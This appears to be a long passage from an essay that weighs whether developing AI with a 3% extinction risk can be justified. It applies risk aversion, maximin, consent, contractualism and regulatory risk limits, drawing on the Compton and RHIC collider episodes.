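Donors often call themselves risk-averse when they mean they don't want to waste their money. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give. She thinks giving to extinction prevention has the highest expected value, but the chance that her gift would prevent extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. She gives to a health charity instead, because that will almost certainly help someone.

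Evie is cautious about her own effect. Someone cautious about how the world turns out might well give more to prevent extinction. The two attitudes give very different values for the work of the contributor in the earlier example, who has a 1 in 3.3 million chance of averting extinction and saves 2,490 lives in expectation. The work is worth about 4,830 lives if the contributor squares the probability that humanity survives, but less than a thousandth of a life if the contributor squares the probability of making a difference, in which case saving one person for certain is far better.

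Greaves and her colleagues argue that caution about one's own effect conflicts with benevolence, because it can lead people to choose a worse prospect for the world. Suppose 10 people in a group will survive if a coin lands heads, and none if it lands tails. One rescue plan saves 10 more people either way. Another saves nobody extra on heads and 21 on tails. The first plan guarantees that the rescuer makes a difference, but it leaves an even chance of 20 or 10 survivors, while the second leaves an even chance of 21 or 10.

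The problem gets worse when many people think this way. In another example, two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one saves four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of their two projects will succeed. Both donors prefer the safe project, so together they save four lives and do some harm, when they could have saved four without the harm by both taking the risk. Similarly, if all 10,000 contributors to the AI safety programme chose to save one life each, they would save 10,000 people and give up 24.9 million expected lives.

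Wanting to matter isn't necessarily wrong, and Greaves and her colleagues allow that it may make a life more meaningful. The post *Better difference-making views* tries to repair the attitude. Its suggestions include no longer treating inaction as the standard of comparison and ignoring which outcomes go with which states of the world.

### How causes compare

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, tests how much these attitudes matter in practice. It compares malaria nets, road-safety laws, campaigns for hens and shrimp, and two kinds of project to reduce existential risk. The riskier of these two kinds has a higher expected value but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

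| Attitude to risk | Result for existential-risk projects |
|---|---|
| Expected value only | From five to about a hundred times as cost-effective as the next best option if the benefits last 10,000 to 100,000 years, and similar to hen campaigns if they last 100 to 1,000 |
| Extra weight on the worst outcomes for the world | Much the same |
| Extra caution when probabilities are uncertain | Riskier projects fall sharply and can become worse than doing nothing, while safer ones can still do well |
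| Aversion to making no difference or causing harm | A little aversion makes riskier projects worse than doing nothing, and a moderate amount does the same to safer ones |

A donor with ordinary caution can reach the last result. Saving ten people for certain has the same expected value as a 1% chance of saving 1,000. A donor who would need at least a 3% chance to choose the gamble should, in one of the models, fund none of the existential-risk projects. That donor is still much less cautious than one who squares the probabilities, who would need a 10% chance.

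Campaigns to free hens from cages did well under almost every attitude to risk, because hens are very likely to be able to suffer, the number affected is enormous and there is evidence that the campaigns work. The results for existential-risk projects depend much more on assumptions. They change greatly between the two time periods, which Rethink Priorities chose to show how little anyone knows about how long the benefits would last. The group says it will keep calculating expected value but also use other rules, to find options that do well under several.

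### Preparing for the worst

The most cautious rule is maximin, which an earlier section applied to a range of probabilities. Here it ranks options by their worst possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Buchak's theory reduces to this rule if it gives no weight to improvements that aren't certain. A person who follows the rule would give up any benefit to avoid a 3% chance of extinction, and would do the same to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance.

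Maximin also assigns no value to making a disaster less likely. If a programme cuts the risk of extinction from 3% to 2.7%, the worst possible outcome is still extinction, so the programme achieves nothing by this standard. A measure counts only if it removes the possibility completely, and hardly any measure against AI risk could do that.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense only when the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the person cares little about gains above what the safest option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that nobody could accept. Extinction clearly meets the third condition. Whether AI meets the first depends on how reliable the estimates are, and someone who is confident that the risk is 3% can't use that condition to defend maximin. The second is the hardest to meet, because many people care a great deal about the cures that AI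 might bring.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, thinks maximin is usually a terrible rule for governments because it would often make people worse off. He accepts that it can be reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic. Even then, he thinks regulators should hesitate if avoiding the danger would be very expensive or mean giving up enormous gains.

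Governments more often appeal to the precautionary principle. In its weak form, which 172 governments discussed at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious damage. That is hard to dispute, and it fits the case for AI safety research at a 3% risk. The strong form forbids using a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein objects that this rules out every option, because a ban carries risks too.

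Delaying AI could also end in extinction, because something else might wipe out humanity during the wait, as in the earlier models of when to launch. If launching and waiting share this worst case, maximin ranks them equally. Choosing between them then requires some idea of which is more likely to end in extinction, and maximin ignores probabilities.

### The rules applied to three percent

The table compares the rules in two decisions. In the first, a planner can launch AI at a 3% risk of extinction or do without it at no risk, and the table shows how much better life must be after a successful launch to justify the risk. In the second, the contributor asks how many lives saved for certain would be worth as much as the work.

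| Rule | Improvement needed to justify a 3% risk | Value of one contributor's work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3.1% | 2,490 lives |
| Squaring the chances of better outcomes for the world | 6.3% | About 4,830 lives |
| The same, at Buchak's limit | 8.2% | About 6,130 lives |
| Logarithm of value, with extinction at zero | No improvement is enough | More than any number |
| Squaring the chances of better effects from one's own action | 6.3% | Less than a thousandth of a life |
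| Maximin | No improvement is enough | Nothing |

Ordinary risk aversion changes the planner's answer only modestly, and a planner who expects AI to double the value of people's lives would launch under any of the rules that give a percentage. The contributor's answer varies far more, because it depends on whether the contributor is cautious about humanity's fate or about their own effect. A government considering the whole programme has less reason to worry about making no difference. The programme has a 1 in 333 chance of averting extinction, and even after squaring that chance, it is worth about 75,000 lives.

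The planner also assumes that doing without AI is perfectly safe. If it carried a 1% risk of extinction from other causes, and a successful launch removed that risk, the improvement needed would fall to 2.1% by expected value and 4.2% with squaring. Maximin would no longer favour doing without AI.

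## Consent and standards of acceptable risk

A planner who launches AI at a 3% risk of extinction gambles with other people's lives, even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm. Some critics think this is wrong because those people haven't consented. Others would forbid any risk of extinction above a fixed limit, as governments limit the risk from nuclear waste and other hazards.

### The argument from consent

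Stuart Russell's complaint that companies are playing Russian roulette with the human race relies on an argument like this:

1. Nobody may expose a person to a serious risk of death that the person has not accepted.
2. Developing AI with a 3% chance of causing extinction exposes every living person to a serious risk of death.
3. Most people have not accepted that risk.

Hence no company or state may develop such AI.

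The consent argument applies to one bystander as much as to 8.3 billion, and it doesn't depend on the value of future lives. It also allows people to take risks for themselves. Bostrom's heart patient can consent to a dangerous operation, but not on behalf of everyone else in the hospital.

People constantly put others at risk without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and aircraft endanger people on the ground. A child who has had the oral polio vaccine can pass the weakened live virus to other people, and in very rare cases it paralyses them. If each of these activities needed everyone's consent, any one person could block it.

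Forbidding only harm that is certain to happen would be no better. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who points out that even someone who aims a gun at your head and pulls the trigger isn't certain to hurt you, because the gun might misfire.

The first premise therefore depends on what counts as a serious risk. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that an American has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a car accident over ten years. A 3% risk is 30 times as large, so someone could consistently accept driving and reject AI. But the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 2,000 per decade, which is less than the risk from cars. A critic who accepts driving but still thinks this risk is too high needs an objection other than its size.

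Voters can also accept a risk through their governments, as when they elect people who set speed limits. This might satisfy the third premise without a worldwide poll, but a government can consent only on behalf of its own citizens. If the United States permitted a launch, about 96% of the people exposed to the risk would have had no vote. A treaty would come closer to general consent, though many governments that might sign one are not elected.

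### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tries to explain why driving is acceptable without giving up the right not to be put at risk. He proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they can all get to work, and people who never drive still benefit from ambulances and deliveries. People who live under a flight path can also fly, and people who might catch the polio vaccine virus are much less likely to catch ordinary polio.

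Extinction would kill everyone, so everyone shares the risk from AI equally, but Hansson also requires that each person benefit. His rule therefore forbids a launch with a 3% risk of extinction that would let one person in 1,100 live for 1,400 years and give nobody else anything, although Bostrom's simplest model allows it. The rule might permit a launch that gave everyone a good chance of much better medicine. Even then, critics could call the launch unfair if a few companies decided when everyone else had to take the risk.

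MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the survey of 272 experts, reports a similar imbalance. The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave developers and governments the main responsibility for preventing harm. MIT notes that this division is normal for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, where compulsory standards and legal liability help protect the public. Liability can't do the same for extinction because nobody would be left to sue or pay, so any compensation would have to be paid before the AI system was launched.

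### What each person could object to

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. Contractualists compare individual complaints instead of adding them up. Rüger illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann's life and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Ann has the strongest complaint, so a contractualist would save her. For the same reason, contractualists give no weight to the total of 249 million expected deaths in itself.

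It is less clear how strong a complaint someone has about a death that may never happen. Johann Frick, the philosopher who values humanity's survival for its own sake, discusses a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Two of his vaccines are:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.

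Rüger scores death as 0, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and full health as 10. Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. Frick judges by prospects, so he chooses Vaccine 2, as would any parent who cared only about their own child. Contractualists who judge by outcomes choose Vaccine 1, because about 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2 and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

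On the same scale, a 3% risk of extinction lowers a healthy person who gains nothing from AI from 10 to 9.7, giving them a complaint of 0.3 against launching. A seriously ill person at 2 whom AI would restore to full health rises to 9.7, and so has a complaint of 7.7 against not launching. Since contractualists don't add complaints together, one such patient's complaint would outweigh those of billions of healthy people. Contractualism could therefore favour the launch, even though it is designed to stop the combined interests of many people from overriding an individual's claims.

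A contractualist might reply that endangering someone is worse than failing to cure them, but in this example endangering them would have to be about 26 times as bad to change the result. A better reply is that a slower, safer route might also produce the cure, though perhaps too late for this patient.

Judging by outcomes has a different problem. Vaccine 2 will almost certainly kill a child, but there is a 97% chance that AI will kill nobody. If contractualists count a possible death as much as a certain one, they must forbid driving as well as AI. If they discount the complaint by the probability that anyone dies, they must treat a 3% chance of killing everyone as no worse than a 3% chance of killing one person, because the strongest individual complaint is the same. To avoid that conclusion, they have to give some weight to the number of people who would die.

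Rüger mainly objects to judging a risk by each person's prospects. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose between killing the one behind ordinary glass and injuring the 25 behind thick glass, which would lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque and you can't tell who is where, each hostage has better prospects if you choose the killing, with an expected wellbeing of 9.62 rather than 9.52. Rüger thinks it shouldn't matter whether you can see into the boxes. This is a smaller problem for the risk of extinction itself, since nobody would survive, but it affects how the benefits count. People might all accept the risk while any of them could be among the winners, then object once they learned who the winners were.

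Contractualists also disagree with longtermists about what makes extinction wrong. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four possible reasons: people would never be born, civilisation would be lost, living people would suffer or die, and they would suffer psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count, because only they give a particular person grounds for complaint. On this view, imposing a 3% risk of violent extinction is still a serious wrong, but the loss of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives does not make it worse.

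In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge Finneron-Burns and Frick on this point. Derek Parfit argued late in his life that existing can be good for someone even if it isn't better for them than never existing. If he was right, possible people might have some claim to be born, though it could be much weaker than a living person's claim not to be killed.

### How regulators set limits

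Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates risks to workers and the public, divides risks into three bands. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is normally unacceptable whatever the benefit. Below about 1 in a million a year, the regulator seldom requires further reductions. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

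Limits for particular industries can be stricter. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cites British rules for nuclear waste sites that require the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed to stay below one in 100,000. Operators must keep reducing that risk until it is below one in a million. American and European aviation authorities require any failure capable of destroying an airliner to have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour.

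Kent estimates a similar limit for extinction by starting with a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people at a waste site. A danger to all six billion people then alive would have to be about a billion times less likely to cause the same number of expected deaths, which gives a limit of around 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year is less demanding. PC Gamer quotes him as saying the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk "from asteroids and so on". According to The New World, he compares this with nuclear power, where people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can measure the safeguards. He wants developers to prove they meet the limit before they release a system.

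The table compares these limits with the 2022 tournament's median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the period. The experts' median of 3% works out to about 1 in 2,600 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1 in 20,000.

| Limit | Highest yearly risk | Experts' 3% compared with the limit | Superforecasters' 0.38% compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| British limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 4 times | Half |
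| Nuclear waste, upper limit | 1 in 100,000 | 40 times | 5 times |
| Nuclear waste, target | 1 in 1 million | 400 times | 50 times |
| Russell's limit for extinction | 1 in 100 million | 40,000 times | 5,000 times |
| Kent's limit for extinction | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 400 billion times | 50 billion times |

The first three limits apply to risks to individuals or small groups. A risk that barely meets such a limit for one person living near a factory would be much harder to defend if the same accident could kill everyone on Earth.

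Kent discusses a standard much like Russell's that some physicists called the asteroid test. It allows an artificial risk of extinction that is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, which Kent puts at between one in a billion and one in 100 million a year. Kent doubts that one danger can justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly defend itself by pointing to the much larger number of natural deaths. With today's population, Russell's limit would permit 83 expected deaths a year.

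### Compton's three in a million

People have discussed a limit on acceptable extinction risk at least once before. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and burn up the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory that built the bomb, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton supposedly decided to stop the project if the chance of disaster was above three in a million. A 3% risk is 10,000 times that limit.

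The evidence for this limit is weak. It comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck gives the figure in her own words and adds that the work continued because the probability was calculated to be "slightly less" than three in a million. Elsewhere in the article, she quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which suggests that he wouldn't have accepted any risk.

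Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. When another physicist repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible". Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Bethe thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview that Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the question.

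Kent found no probability in the scientists' later report on the problem, nor any basis for calculating one. But he thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected the story even though it made him look reckless. Bethe suggested to Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head".

Later writers have also changed the number. Horgan's article gives one in three million, which is nine times lower. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives 3 in 100,000, which is ten times higher. The paper calls the story apocryphal but still names the probability of losing control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant".

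The episode better illustrates how few people may take part in such a decision. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, praises the scientists for checking the danger, but notes that wartime secrecy prevented outside review and that they had strong reasons to want the bomb to be safe. He questions whether one country, let alone a handful of scientists, could decide for everyone that the checks were thorough enough. He suggests that a separate team could have repeated the analysis and another could have argued for stopping.

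In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would have a yield of five megatons. The actual yield was three times that, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. If calculations of this kind have even a 1% chance of a serious error, and an error would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the overall risk is 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit.

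### The collider and the certain deaths

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this was impossible, but two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, and the Moon has survived them for 4.5 billion years. The groups used facts like these to calculate upper limits on the risk.

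One group, at the European laboratory CERN, concluded that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. Kent multiplied this limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The same calculation gives up to 60,000 expected deaths for the other group's most cautious figure, 1 in 100,000. An earlier draft of that group's report had described a risk of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but the group withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it.

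CERN's physicists also wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. At their upper bound on the risk, running it that long would have had about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent asked whether anyone would approve the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, which is roughly 1 in 50 million multiplied by a world population of 6 billion. He guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths, and was sure that no government would accept 120. He therefore concluded that an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the risk wasn't reassuring enough by itself. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

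Kent considers even this test too lenient. A risk-averse person should find a small chance of killing everyone worse than the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. The test also leaves out future generations. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, Kent's limit falls from 1 in 10¹⁵ a year to 1 in 10²² a year. The assumptions about risk aversion and future generations are separate, and a critic can reject either.

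By Kent's test, a 3% risk of extinction from AI is acceptable only if people would approve a technology certain to kill 249 million people. At the superforecasters' estimate, they would have to accept 32 million deaths. The 3% is the median expert's estimate of the risk, whereas the collider figure of 1 in 50 million was the highest risk consistent with the evidence, and the true risk may have been zero.

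### When a limit forbids a good bargain

People who reason from expected value object that a fixed limit on risk can forbid something everyone would choose. Suppose a virus will kill a million children, and the only effective vaccine kills one child in 1,000. A rule against medicines with more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would prevent 1,000 deaths from the vaccine but let all million children die, and every parent would want to break it.

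This is a good objection to a limit that ignores benefits, but it doesn't defeat the argument from consent. The vaccine is acceptable partly because every family would agree to it. People disagree about whether AI is worth a 3% risk, and some would expect to gain very little.

Kent answers that his test already includes benefits, because people who imagine a collider that kills 120 people also imagine the discoveries it would make possible. People who count benefits can accept a very large number of deaths. Roads kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and few want to close them. The experts' 3% risk from AI implies about 3.2 million expected deaths a year, so someone who thought AI would be much more useful than roads might accept that risk. Kent allows that benefits could justify a risk above his limit, but says its defenders would have to argue that the risk was worth taking and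 couldn't call it negligible.

Using a limit requires an estimate of the probability, so Shendruk's doubts about such estimates apply here too. But it may be enough to know whether the risk is above or below the limit. Even a 0.1% risk by 2100 is about 1,300 times Russell's limit. The commenter who guessed one in ten million over ten years would put AI exactly at the limit. Nobody has a reliable way to show that a risk is so low, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers who must prove safety, as Russell wants, may be unable to launch a system that is actually safe, but they may launch an unsafe one if critics must prove danger instead.

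Lawmakers would also have to decide what the limit covers. NDTV reports that Russell wants governments to set an acceptable level for each type of harm. If that level applied to each AI system separately, the total risk could rise with every launch. If 10,000 systems each carried an independent risk of three in a million, the limit Buck attributed to Compton, the combined risk would be about 3%.
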